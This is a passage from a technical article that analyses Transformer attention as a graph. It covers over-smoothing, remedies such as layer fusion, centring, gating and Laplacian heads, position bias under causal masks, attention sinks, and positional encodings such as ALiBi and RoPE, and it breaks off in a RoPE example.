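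The best layer depends on the task. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of each layer and found the highest accuracy at 25% to 75% of the depth, where compression is strongest. Next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. The researchers suggest that compression helps classification by discarding irrelevant detail. However, when one long vector causes the low entropy, the entropy barely reflects how many directions the other tokens occupy, so the middle layers might suit classification for reasons unrelated to compression.

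### A rollout that predicts collapse

Rola compared the prediction from attention alone with the behaviour of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. For each of 512 images, he computed the attention rollout on the 256 image patches, then averaged the rollouts. The Dobrushin coefficient κ of the average was 0.093 for the small model and 0.075 for the base model, both with 12 layers, and 0.0022 for the large model, with 24 layers.

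If this average rollout described everything that happens to the features, every patch would end with almost the same mixture of the original patches. A feature that ranged from 0 to 1 across the patches would end with a range of at most 0.0022.

Averaging over images can only lower κ, so the figure for a typical single image may be higher. Rola's layer-by-layer upper bound for single images averages 0.065 in the large model, so the mean κ of the separate rollouts lies between 0.0022 and 0.065. An average image would therefore keep at most 6.5% of its original spread.

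Yet DINOv2's patch features work well for semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, and for estimating depth from a single image. Rola cites these results from DINOv2's developers and argues that neither task would be possible if the patches had become interchangeable. This is stronger evidence against identical patches than against very similar ones, since a classifier could in principle magnify small differences. A direct measurement would show how similar the patches are.

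The theorem behind this prediction still holds, but it limits the spread of Rx, where R is the rollout, and DINOv2 does not compute Rx. DINOv2 applies value-output matrices, normalisation and feed-forward layers, and it multiplies each branch's output by learned factors, whereas the rollout weights the residual connection and attention by ½ each. The rollout also averages the heads, and the averaged matrix has a κ no higher than the average κ of the separate heads.

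In the three-token example, the attention matrices are the same whether the value-output weight is −1 or +1, and so is the rollout, which omits that weight. Over four layers the rollout has κ of at most 0.675⁴, or 0.21, so a spread of 1 should shrink to 0.21 or less. With a weight of +1, the features matched the rollout apart from a factor of two per layer, but with a weight of −1, the actual spread after four layers was 0.357. A small κ for a rollout therefore can't establish that a trained model over-smooths.

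### Combining layers

If smoothing harms a Transformer, reducing it should help. Shi and colleagues left attention unchanged and combined the features of all BERT's layers in the final output. One version uses a learned weighted sum, another takes the largest value of each feature across the layers, and a third, gate fusion, uses separate layer weights for each token.

Gate fusion raised BERT's GLUE average from 83.8 to 85.1 and ALBERT's from 81.8 to 82.7. On the first version of SQuAD, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 79.7% to 80.7%. The main drawback is the memory needed to keep every layer's features for the learned sum. Taking the largest value instead needs no extra parameters and reached 84.7 on GLUE with BERT.

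The final output tokens became less alike on all three datasets Shi and colleagues checked. But BERT normally classifies a text from the features of one special token at its start, so the GLUE classifiers don't compare the final token vectors with one another. Fusion also gives the classifiers direct access to early features, which could help even if the last layer's tokens were perfectly distinct. In the examples the paper shows, common words such as "a" and "is" drew more on shallow layers, while "women", "water" and "fish" drew more on deep ones.

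### Centring the attention weights

*Centered Self-Attention Layers* replaces Â with Â − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of ones. This subtracts 1/n from every weight, so each row sums to zero instead of one. A token then receives the difference between its attention-weighted average and the plain average of all tokens, which is zero when all tokens are equal.

The subtraction has to come after softmax, although the paper also writes it as a constant added to the scores, which softmax would cancel.

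The clearest gain came in weakly supervised segmentation, where a model learns to outline objects from labels that only name what is in the image. The test used class activation maps, which show how strongly each patch supports a category. The maps are scored by dividing the overlap between predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averaging over categories. With only a classifier on the last layer, centring raised this score from 28.1 to 56.1. With the full training procedure, it improved the final segmentation from 68.9 to 71.8.

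Less smoothing is a plausible explanation here, because segmentation depends on differences between patches. Results from an additional classifier on the third-to-last layer support this. Without centring, the maps from that layer scored 57.8 and those from the last layer 26.3, so the final layers were losing spatial detail. With centring, the last layer reached 57.2. Centring adds no parameters, but under the full training procedure it lowered the intermediate maps' score from 66.3 to 63.5.

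The paper measures rank only in networks with untrained weights. One simulation sets every weight matrix to the identity, and the other draws all weights between 0 and 1. According to the eigenvalue account of value-output matrices, both choices favour a pattern shared by all tokens. Initial weights are ordinarily spread around zero, so the simulations don't establish how much smoothing would occur in a typical newly initialised Transformer.

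Centring also helped graph convolutional networks. On Cora, after separate tuning, it raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network from 20.1% to 71.3%. A two-layer network with centring reached 82.4%, so the extra layers still did not improve accuracy.

### Attention as a polynomial filter

*Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, by Choi and colleagues, treats Â as the simplest of many possible graph filters. It replaces Â with

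w₀I + w₁Â + w_K Âᴷ,

where the three weights are learned and K is a chosen power. A pattern with eigenvalue λ is then multiplied by w₀ + w₁λ + w_Kλᴷ instead of λ. A filter can therefore strengthen differences between tokens relative to their shared part, which Â alone cannot do.

To save computation, the method replaces Âᴷ with Â + (K − 1)(Â² − Â). This is exact for K = 2 but can be far off for larger powers. For λ = 0.5 and K = 4, the true factor is 0.0625, but the approximation gives −0.25. The paper's error bound is 2√n·K, but no power of Â has a norm above √n, so the bound allows errors several times larger than the matrix. In practice the method learns a quadratic filter, so its success does not show that tokens benefit from K steps along the attention graph.

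| Model and test | Original | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, 12 layers, ImageNet accuracy | 79.8% | 81.1% |
| DeiT-S, 24 layers, ImageNet accuracy | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| BERT, GLUE average | 82.51 | 83.58 |
| RoBERTa, GLUE average | 85.87 | 86.79 |
| GPT-2, mean perplexity on three datasets (lower is better) | 18.806 | 18.764 |

The filter adds at most a few hundred parameters, but computing with Â² takes time. Training BERT on GLUE took up to 36 seconds longer per epoch. Using the filter in every second layer reduced the overhead, to about 7% in one test. The GLUE comparison may also slightly overstate the method's benefit, because Choi and colleagues chose the filter's settings separately for each task.

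In DeiT-S, the filter slowed the rise in cosine similarity with depth. If smoothing had limited the deeper model, we would expect the filter to make extra layers more useful. However, doubling the depth improved the original model's accuracy by 0.7 points and the filtered model's by only 0.4. The filtered model started from a higher accuracy, which may have left less room for improvement, but the result does not support the idea that the filter removed a barrier to depth.

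### Gating the output

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the output of attention by a gate that depends on the receiving token. If a head uses a single gate g_i for token i, its output becomes

g_i Σ_j Â_ij v_j.

The weights in row i then sum to g_i instead of one. In graph terms, the gate can vary the total weight of the edges into a token, which softmax normalisation otherwise fixes. When the gate is near zero, that head barely changes the token.

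Non-linear gates consistently improved performance, though they must be computed for every token. The tests included a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The paper attributes the improvement to the non-linear step that the gate puts between the value and output matrices, which would otherwise combine into one low-rank linear map, and to many of the gate's values being close to zero. The gate also eliminates attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

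Closing a gate reduces mixing, so the method may also reduce smoothing. But a non-linear step makes attention more expressive even when the tokens are already distinct, so better performance alone doesn't show that smoothing was the original problem.

### A change that increases smoothing

Zhang and Papyan replaced Â with the graph Laplacian I − Â in some heads, which they call Laplacian heads. This is the polynomial filter with w₀ = 1, w₁ = −1 and w_K = 0. In their trained models it made tokens more alike, although one might expect it to sharpen the differences between them.

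The value-output weight decides which happens. For the three-token example with a residual connection, the factors per layer have these absolute values:

| Attention matrix | Shared, w = 1 | Differences, w = 1 | Shared, w = −1 | Differences, w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Â | 2 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Â − 11ᵀ/n | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.76 |
| I − Â | 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.27 |

With w = −1, a Laplacian head computes X − (I − Â)X = ÂX, a full averaging step, even though the layer has a residual connection. With w = 1, it strongly amplifies differences between tokens. The effect of centring depends on the sign in the same way, so centring doesn't guarantee distinct tokens either. Training can produce either sign, separately for different directions in feature space.

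In image classifiers, the cosine similarity between patches rose more steeply with depth as the number of Laplacian heads grew. Accuracy also rose, although the change adds no parameters. At the settings that worked best for the original models, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.45% to 82.73% with three Laplacian heads out of twelve, and CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.12% to 77.04% with twelve.

Language models also improved. Zhang and Papyan trained models with 135 million, 477 million and 1.45 billion parameters, and at each size the error was lowest when every head was Laplacian. In the largest model, the error fell from 0.6850 to 0.6790 bits per byte of text. The features concentrated in fewer directions, but groups of tokens with the same next word became easier to separate from the rest. Removing differences within a group can make the prediction easier, as long as the groups stay apart.

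The benefit was less consistent on tasks that need detail at each location. In a small image model trained without labels, making three of the six heads Laplacian raised a segmentation score from 30.27 to 32.11. With all six, the score was 30.04, about the same as the original model's, although accuracy on whole images still improved. Merging patches is less of a problem for naming the main object than for outlining objects, which requires some patches to stay distinct.

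### The vanishing-gradient diagnosis

Arroyo and colleagues write that newer work emphasises vanishing gradients as the reason deep graph networks fail, whereas researchers blamed over-smoothing "until very recently". A gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Computing it for an early layer involves multiplying the Jacobians of all later layers, which are the matrices of derivatives of each layer's output with respect to its input.

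If every Jacobian has a norm of about λ, the product over k layers has a norm of at most about λᵏ. For λ = 0.5 and 20 layers, this is about one millionth, and the early layers hardly learn. If λ is above one, the gradients can explode instead. The problem first became known in recurrent networks, which apply the same update at every step of a sequence.

Repeated averaging by the attention matrix can both make tokens alike and make gradients vanish. In a model with one feature per token, a fixed attention matrix Â, a value-output weight w and no residual connection, the output after k layers is wᵏÂᵏx, and the derivative of output i with respect to input j is wᵏ(Âᵏ)_ij. If the error depends on the difference between two output tokens, its gradient with respect to the input is proportional to the difference between the corresponding rows of wᵏÂᵏ, whose L1 norm is at most 2|w|ᵏκ(Â)ᵏ.

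Either problem can occur alone. When w = 1, the tokens merge, but the gradient of their average does not vanish, because that gradient's entries always sum to one. When w = ½ and each token attends only to itself, every gradient halves at each layer, but the tokens keep their relative differences.

Residual connections help with both smoothing and vanishing gradients, since they preserve differences between tokens and add the identity to each Jacobian. We therefore can't tell from their success which diagnosis is right. Noci and colleagues found that the gradients of the query and key weights vanish when tokens merge, but this doesn't settle the question either, because smoothing causes the gradient problem in that case.

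The same ambiguity affects the strongest evidence that smoothing limits BERT. Shi and colleagues found that doubling BERT's depth to 24 layers improved it only when they added fusion. BERT uses post-norm, and *Centered Self-Attention Layers* cites findings that post-norm Transformers often suffer from vanishing gradients, while pre-norm ones tend to over-smooth. Fusion connects every layer directly to the output, so it shortens the gradients' path as well as supplying less similar features. Blocking the gradients along the fusion connections while keeping the features would separate the two effects.

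## What does the causal graph explain about the weight of early tokens?

Under a causal mask, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the first token can influence every token and the last only itself. If attention alone moved information, the first token would end up with all the weight. The causal graph explains much less about attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, because sinks also form in models without a causal mask.

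### Edges that run one way

The causal mask reduces the complete attention graph to the self-loops and the edges j → i with j < i, so every entry of Â above the diagonal is zero and the first row is (1, 0, …, 0). Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, calls the first token a "natural global anchor", since every later token can attend to it and it can attend to none of them.

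*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a centre node as one with directed paths to every other node. Without a mask, every token is a centre node, but with a causal mask, only the first token is.

The mask also makes the attention matrix triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, the weights that tokens give themselves. They are all real, and the first is 1. If every other token gives itself a weight below 1, the long-run weights are π = (1, 0, …, 0), because a random walker on this graph can only stay where it is or move to an earlier token, and it can never leave the first.

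### Uniform attention

Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. With three tokens, the rows of Â are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so after one layer the last token has a weight of 0.33 on the first. In the second layer, it averages three vectors whose weights on the first token are 1, 0.5 and 0.33, which gives 0.61. In the third, it averages 1, 0.75 and 0.61, which gives 0.79. Over the three layers, there are six paths to token 3 from token 1, three from token 2 and one from token 3 itself.

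*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the exact weights for any number of tokens and layers. For the last of three tokens, the weight on the first after k layers is 1 − 2/2ᵏ + 1/3ᵏ. In a very long text, the general formula gives the first tenth of the tokens 10% of the last token's weight after one layer, 33% after two, 60% after three and 80% after four. A walker who starts at token 1,000 takes about 8.5 steps on average to reach the first token, because each step moves the walker to a random earlier position or leaves them in place.

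### The first-token theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that the weight also converges to the first token when the attention weights are learned and depend on the text. Let P be the product of the attention matrices of layers 0 to t, so that P_ij is the cumulative weight of output token i on input token j. Then P_i1 tends to 1 for every token i, and for every later input token j > 1,

P_ij ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ,

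where C is less than 1 and ε is a lower limit on the weight of every edge that the mask allows.

The theorem assumes one head per layer, no residual connections, and fixed limits on the size of the query and key matrices and of the products of the value matrices. As in the earlier proof for graph attention networks, these limits ensure that such an ε exists. Each token at or after position j then puts at least (j − 1)ε of its attention on the tokens before j. Those tokens contain no information from j, because no path in the graph leads from j to them. Each layer therefore multiplies the largest cumulative weight on j by at most 1 − (j − 1)ε.

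The bound is a poor guide to the speed of convergence in a long text. The last of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 attention weights that sum to 1, so ε is at most 0.001, and the bound for token 2 falls by no more than 0.1% per layer. Uniform attention converges far faster than this.

The centre nodes depend on the mask. A sliding-window mask lets each token attend to only a fixed number of recent tokens. With 1,000 tokens and a window of 100, information from the first token takes 11 layers to reach the last, but the cumulative weight still converges to the first token. A prefix mask lets the first K tokens attend to one another and all later tokens attend to them. The cumulative weight then converges to these K tokens as a group, and each keeps a positive share.

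### Adding the residual connection

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, had already derived a first-token limit that includes residual connections, but with the same attention matrix in every layer. (Arroyo and colleagues describe it as a limit of growing context, whereas the proof lets the number of layers grow.)

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, allow both the attention matrix and the strength of the residual to vary. They replace Â with (1 − λ_t)I + λ_tÂ, where λ_t is attention's share of layer t. Under boundedness assumptions close to those of Wu and colleagues, all the weight goes to the first token if the shares λ_t add up to infinity over the layers. If their sum is finite, every token keeps some weight on itself. A constant share, such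 as the ½ in attention rollout, adds up to infinity, so it only delays the collapse. With uniform attention, the last of three tokens has these weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3:

| Layers | Attention only | Residual and attention at ½ each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |
| 12 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 |

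Real networks have finitely many layers, so the outcome in practice depends on how much mixing those layers add up to. Herasimchyk and colleagues used the activations of trained models to estimate how each layer's output is split between attention and the residual. They then compared the resulting token weights with the measured influence of each input token, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much weight must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 for attention alone and 0.09 with the estimated splits. A constant half-and-half split did about as badly as leaving the residual out.

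### Poor recall from the middle

Language models tend to use information at the start or end of a long input better than information in the middle. This U-shaped pattern is called "lost in the middle", after a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 and Claude answered questions less accurately when the relevant document was in the middle of the input. The table above shows a similar pattern after two and three layers with the residual. The middle token gets the least weight because the mask adds weight to the first token and the residual adds weight to the last.

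Chowdhury argues that the pattern is therefore present before training. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 input tokens, the gradient of the last output with respect to each input token was large for tokens near the start and end of the input and small for those in between. Removing the model's rotary positional encoding made almost no difference.

The derivation fits the start of the curve better than the end. In Chowdhury's formula, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-to-last, then jumps at the last. A document near the end of the input would therefore have less influence than one in the middle, yet models recall documents near the end well. The extra weight on recent documents must come from something else, such as positional encodings or training. Barbero and colleagues attribute the good recall near the end to a preference for recent tokens that models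 learn in training.

The mask and the residual also do not guarantee that the curve rises at both ends. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) gives a counterexample, a causal layer whose value matrix is zero. No information then passes along the edges, and if the error depends equally on every output token, all input tokens have equal influence.

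Wu and colleagues tested the effect of position in small attention-only networks. The input was a sequence of eight items, each with a label, followed by a query item whose label the network had to find among the eight. In the training data, the answer was equally likely to be at any position. For testing, they placed the same item at two positions and compared accuracy when the correct label was at the earlier position with accuracy when it was at the later one, so any difference must come from position. Networks with more layers favoured earlier positions more strongly, as the theorem predicts. Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens reduced this bias.

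None of these networks showed the "lost in the middle" pattern. The U-shape appeared only when the training data placed the answer at the first or last position, and only in networks with positional encodings. Those networks learned to favour both positions, with or without a causal mask. Networks with the mask but no positional encoding learned to favour the first position but not the last. In this setting, the training data and the encodings produced the U-shape, and the causal graph accounts only for the preference for the first position.

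Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, suggest another reason for poor recall from the middle of a text. Middle tokens lie on many of the indirect paths between the two ends, and may lose their own content by passing on other tokens' content. Their theorem, which puts an upper limit on how strongly one token can influence another, is compatible with this idea but does not test it.

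### Different inputs with the same final vector

A model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector alone, so any input information it uses must fit into that vector. In graph networks, squeezing signals from many nodes into a fixed-size vector can erase the influence of distant nodes, an effect researchers call over-squashing. In a causal Transformer, every earlier token is one edge away from the last token, but in a long text many tokens share the last token's attention.

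Barbero and colleagues prove that a text and the same text with its last token repeated can lead to almost the same final vector. They call this representational collapse. The difference between the two vectors tends to zero as the text gets longer, provided that the features are bounded and positional information fades with distance.

An example with uniform attention shows why. If a text has n − 1 tokens with the feature 0 followed by one token with the feature 1, the last token has the value 1 + 1/n after an attention layer with a residual connection. Adding a second token with the feature 1 to the end makes the last token's value 1 + 2/(n + 1). The two values are 1.010 and 1.020 for n = 100, and 1.001 and 1.002 for n = 1,000.

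Rounding then removes the difference entirely. Many language models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 (1/128) apart, so 1.001 and 1.002 both round to 1. A head can delay this by concentrating on a few tokens, but if its scores are bounded, the weight on any single token still tends to zero as the text grows.

The proof works only if the two inputs end in the same token. Otherwise the residual connection carries different features to the two outputs and can keep them from converging. Lee describes representational collapse as affecting sequences that differ only in their last token, which the theorem does not cover.

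Barbero and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 7B two sequences of 1s, the second one digit longer than the first. At a length of about 50, the final vectors differed by little more than the smallest difference the number format could represent. The vectors stayed apart at greater lengths when the digits varied. Adding a comma after every third digit also kept them apart when the task was to copy a string of 1s.

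They link this to errors in Gemini 1.5, a leading model in 2024. When they asked it for the last digit of a string of ones ending in 0, it began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the 0 came first, which fits the advantage of early tokens. However, a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably. The hint adds no information about the digit, so the model must still have had access to the 0. This suggests that the errors came more from failing to attend to the right token than from a loss of precision.

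Counting errors also grew quickly with length. Gemini's most common answer was 100, which suggests it was estimating rather than counting. The normalisation of attention is another obstacle to counting. Without a mask or positional encodings, each digit gets exactly the same features in "10" as in "1100", because the weights depend only on the proportion of ones and zeros. The number of tokens would affect the degree d_i, but softmax divides it out. A causal mask restores some of this information. With uniform attention, for example, the last of n tokens gives the first a weight of 1/n. But 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only 0.0001, so precision again limits how far such a model could count.

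### Attention sinks as centre nodes

In trained language models, the first token often dominates single attention matrices as well as their product. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that many heads in Llama 3.1 give it more than 80% of their attention on average. These heads made up 46% of the total in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. Under uniform causal attention, the first of 1,000 tokens would receive only 0.75% of the attention in a layer.

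Wu and colleagues explain sinks by the position of centre nodes in the graph. This correctly predicts where sinks form in several kinds of model. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that with a sliding-window mask, sinks still form on the first token of the text, not at the start of each window. It also found that with a prefix mask, they form on all the prefix tokens. Wu and colleagues found similar patterns in their own small networks, most clearly with wide windows.

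Their theorem, however, concerns the product of many attention matrices, whereas a sink is a feature of a single one. Uniform attention makes the cumulative weight converge to the first token without any layer having a sink. The same objection applies to Chowdhury's claim that the geometry of the mask is the "true origin" of sinks. Training runs by Barbero and colleagues also suggest that the graph is not sufficient to cause sinks, because their models had a causal mask from the start but developed sinks only as training went on. The mask is not necessary either, because researchers had earlier observed similar behaviour in BERT, which has no causal mask.

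### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

Softmax makes every token distribute a total weight of 1, even when no other token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes sinks as a widely discussed consequence of this rule. If a head places 80% of its weight on a token whose value vector is almost zero, the other tokens contribute only the remaining 20%, and the residual connection leaves the receiving token nearly unchanged. Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn sinks because they keep tokens from mixing too much in deep networks and long inputs.

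One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token at the start of the text. The start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax attention needs sinks for tasks like this, where a head should act only after a trigger.

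This brake is not visible in the attention graph alone, because a head that attends only to the first token has a Dobrushin coefficient of zero, as does a head with uniform attention. The first head acts as a brake only because the first token's value vector is small and the residual connection preserves the other features.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change affected the vectors of other tokens much more when they removed the start token. But removing that token can disrupt a model in other ways. In their own 120-million-parameter models, leaving out the start token raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56 when training had always put it first. The larger effect in Gemma could therefore occur because the model no longer works properly.

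The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and with longer contexts. The Llama results agree with the first prediction. To test the second, Barbero and colleagues trained small models on different context lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many more at longer lengths. The benefit of the sinks is less clear. In a separate comparison of ways to combine documents for training, models whose attention stayed within each document had an error of 2.67 whether 28% or 91% of their heads had sinks (here with a threshold of 30%). These models may have been too small for excessive mixing to matter.

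Evidence from other kinds of attention does not decide between the centre-node and brake accounts. Replacing softmax with ReLU reduces sinks, but this fits both accounts, because ReLU can delete edges, as the centre-node account requires, and its weights need not sum to one, as the brake account requires. Gated attention also removes sinks, and this favours the brake account because the gate gives a head another way to contribute nothing.

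### Attention sinks as a product of the scoring function

Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, attributes sinks mainly to the dot product between queries and keys. The three accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Where sinks form | What strengthens them | Without a causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre node | On tokens that can reach all others | More layers | No token stands out |
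| Brake on mixing | On a token with a small value vector | More layers, longer inputs | Sinks form if mixing is a threat |
| Scoring function | On any token that can stand out | Scores that can spread widely | Sinks form with dot-product scores |

Bismuth studied graph Transformers, which apply attention to graph-structured data, on the task of predicting a property of molecules with about 23 atoms each. The atoms are the tokens, every atom can attend to every other, and there is no first token. An atom counts as a sink in a head if it receives more than 30% of the attention, about seven times an equal share. For each layer, the largest fraction of heads that share one sink is averaged over the molecules, and the sink rate is the highest of these averages.

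The GRIT model had a sink rate of only 0.09. It adds the query and key, multiplies the sum by a gate that depends on the graph, limits each component of the result to between 0 and 5, and combines the components into a score. When Bismuth replaced only this score with a dot product and retrained the model, the sink rate rose to 0.68 on the same molecules.

The swap also raised the prediction error from 0.064 to 0.373, partly because the new scores lacked information about the graph. Bismuth therefore compared two models without any graph information. Their errors were almost equal, at 0.542 and 0.543, but the sink rate was 0.21 with the gated score and 0.53 with the dot product. The scoring function still has a large effect on the sink rate, though a smaller one than the original comparison suggests.

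A dot product grows in proportion to the length of the key, so an atom with a long vector can receive most of the attention. In GRIT, most components of the score are already at one of their limits, so a longer vector changes them little. Doubling one atom's vector made it a sink in up to 38.8% of heads with the dot product, but in at most 0.2% with GRIT's score.

This experiment shows that sinks can form without a causal mask or a first token. The graph also can't be the only cause, since the molecules and the possible edges were the same in both models. The graph can still prevent sinks. In a ring of identical atoms, a model that treats interchangeable atoms alike must give each the same attention, whatever its scoring function. A causal mask breaks this kind of symmetry because no two tokens have the same edges, so it may determine which token becomes the sink in a language model, even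 if it does not create the sink.

The results fit only part of the brake account. In the dot-product models, removing attention to the most-attended atom usually did little more harm than removing attention to a random one, so these sinks contributed almost nothing, as the account says. But there was hardly any excessive mixing for them to prevent, and GRIT's atoms grew more distinct over its ten layers without sinks. The need to slow mixing therefore cannot explain every sink, though it might explain why sinks become so common in much deeper language models.

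Bismuth tested only one gated score, and only on molecules. The explanation by vector length also does not carry over directly to language models, where *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token's keys are unusually short. The first token gets high scores because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

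## Is the graph still a full description once positions are encoded?

Positional encodings give a Transformer each token's position by changing either the token features or the attention scores. The attention matrix is still the normalised adjacency matrix of a graph and contains all the weights a head uses to mix the tokens. However, the graph's edges then reflect position as well as content, and results about graphs with unordered nodes may not apply to it.

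### Graphs have no first node

A layer is permutation equivariant if reordering its input tokens only reorders its output. Attention without a mask or positional encodings has this property. Let P be a permutation matrix, so that PX has the same rows as X in a different order. The scores for PX are the old scores with their rows and columns in the new order. Softmax treats each row separately and ignores the order within it, so the new attention matrix is PÂPᵀ. Since PᵀP = I, the head returns

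(PÂPᵀ)(PX)W_h = P(ÂXW_h).

The rest of the block acts on each token separately, so the whole network is equivariant too. Such a network would give "dog" the same final vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

Graph networks require this symmetry. As Joshi notes, the nodes of a graph usually have no canonical order, and renumbering them turns A into PAPᵀ without changing the graph. A prediction about a molecule, for example, should not depend on how its atoms are numbered. The words in a sentence do have an order, and changing it can change the meaning.

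### Absolute encodings

The original Transformer adds a vector p_i to the features of the token at position i before the first layer. The components of p_i come in pairs, sin(ω_k i) and cos(ω_k i), with frequencies ω_k that fall from 1 to about 1/10,000. If x_i stands for the features without the encoding, the score in the first layer is, apart from the factor 1/√d_k,

(x_i + p_i) W_QK (x_j + p_j)ᵀ = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ + x_i W_QK p_jᵀ + p_i W_QK x_jᵀ + p_i W_QK p_jᵀ.

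The first term compares content with content, the middle two compare the content of one token with the position of the other, and the last compares position with position. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so the edge weight A_ij has four factors, and only the first depends on content alone. The edges therefore depend on the node labels i and j, so two copies of the same word have different edges.

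If W_QK is the identity, the last term equals Σ_k cos(ω_k(i − j)), so it depends only on the distance between the tokens. A learned W_QK may not preserve this, so a head can also give more weight to a fixed position, such as the first.

The encodings also pass through the value matrix, so the head moves information about position along its edges. After the first layer, the features mix content and position, so the four terms no longer separate the two cleanly.

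Attention is still equivariant as a function of the sums x_i + p_i. But when two words swap places, the position encodings don't move with them, so the network receives different sums rather than the same sums in a new order.

### ALiBi

Relative encodings change the scores instead of the features. ALiBi, short for Attention with Linear Biases, subtracts m(i − j) from the score between token i and an earlier token j. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes this penalty as fixed, with a slope m that differs between heads. The edge weight becomes

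A_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d_k) · e^(−m(i−j)),

so ALiBi multiplies each content weight by a factor that depends only on distance.

Suppose that all the content scores are equal and that the factor halves with each step back, so m = ln 2. Under a causal mask, the third of three tokens has edge weights of ¼, ½ and 1, which add up to 7/4. Its attention weights are therefore 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The second token has weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and the first attends only to itself. After two layers, the third token's weight on the first is

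1/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 1/3 + 4/7 × 1/7 ≈ 0.32.

Without a residual connection, the third token has these cumulative weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3:

| Layers | No encoding | ALiBi, halving per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.33, 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.62, 0.27, 0.11 |

Every ALiBi layer favours the nearest token, yet after three layers the farthest one has the most weight.

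### Decay within a layer, accumulation over layers

Wu and colleagues, who proved the first-token theorem, describe this trade-off with a formula. After layers 0 to t, the cumulative weight of output token i on input token j is, up to constant factors,

C(t + i − j, i − j) · e^(−m(i−j)).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it counts the paths from j to i. The steps of every path add up to the same distance, i − j, so every path has the same total penalty, and extra layers add paths without increasing that penalty.

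The expression is largest at a distance of about x* = t/(e^m − 1). A steeper slope moves this peak towards recent tokens, and more layers move it towards the start. In the example, e^m = 2, so x* = t, which is 0, 1 and 2 after one, two and three layers. This matches the example's weights, which are largest on token 3 after one layer, token 2 after two and token 1 after three.

The constant factors make the formula less reliable for trained models. They depend on how widely the content scores vary, and they compound with every layer, so the true peak can differ from the one the formula gives.

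Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a comparison that has no such constants and allows for residual connections. Adding an encoding that favours recent tokens never increases the last token's cumulative weight on any opening stretch of a text. This holds if, without the encoding, later tokens put no more weight on any opening stretch than earlier tokens do.

They also tested how much the positional factor explains by itself. For five ALiBi models with 7 to 176 billion parameters, they set every content score to zero, leaving only the mask and the slopes, and combined the resulting attention matrices with the measured strength of each layer's residual connection. The Wasserstein distance between the resulting profiles and the measured influence of each position was 0.02 to 0.15, compared with at least 0.61 without the residual. The measured influence was an average over 1,000 texts, which would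 have cancelled out much of the effect of content, so the match doesn't mean that content matters little in any single text.

### RoPE

*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes rotary positional encoding (RoPE) as the dominant method in many leading language models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of components and treats each pair as a vector in a plane. It rotates pair c of the token at position i by an angle of iθ_c, where θ_c is the fixed angle that pair turns per position.

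Let ψ_c be the angle from the query's arrow to the key's arrow before the rotation. Rotating them by iθ_c and jθ_c changes this angle to ψ_c − (i − j)θ_c, so the score is

Σ_c |q_c| |k_c| cos((i − j)θ_c − ψ_c).

The positions enter only through the offset i − j, but the offset is inside the same cosine as the angle ψ_c, which comes from the content. So RoPE, unlike ALiBi, doesn't multiply a content weight by a separate positional factor.

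Suppose a head has a single pair that turns by 60° per token, and that the lengths |q| and |k| multiply to 2. If a query has the same angle ψ to the keys of the four most recent tokens, including its own, their attention weights are:

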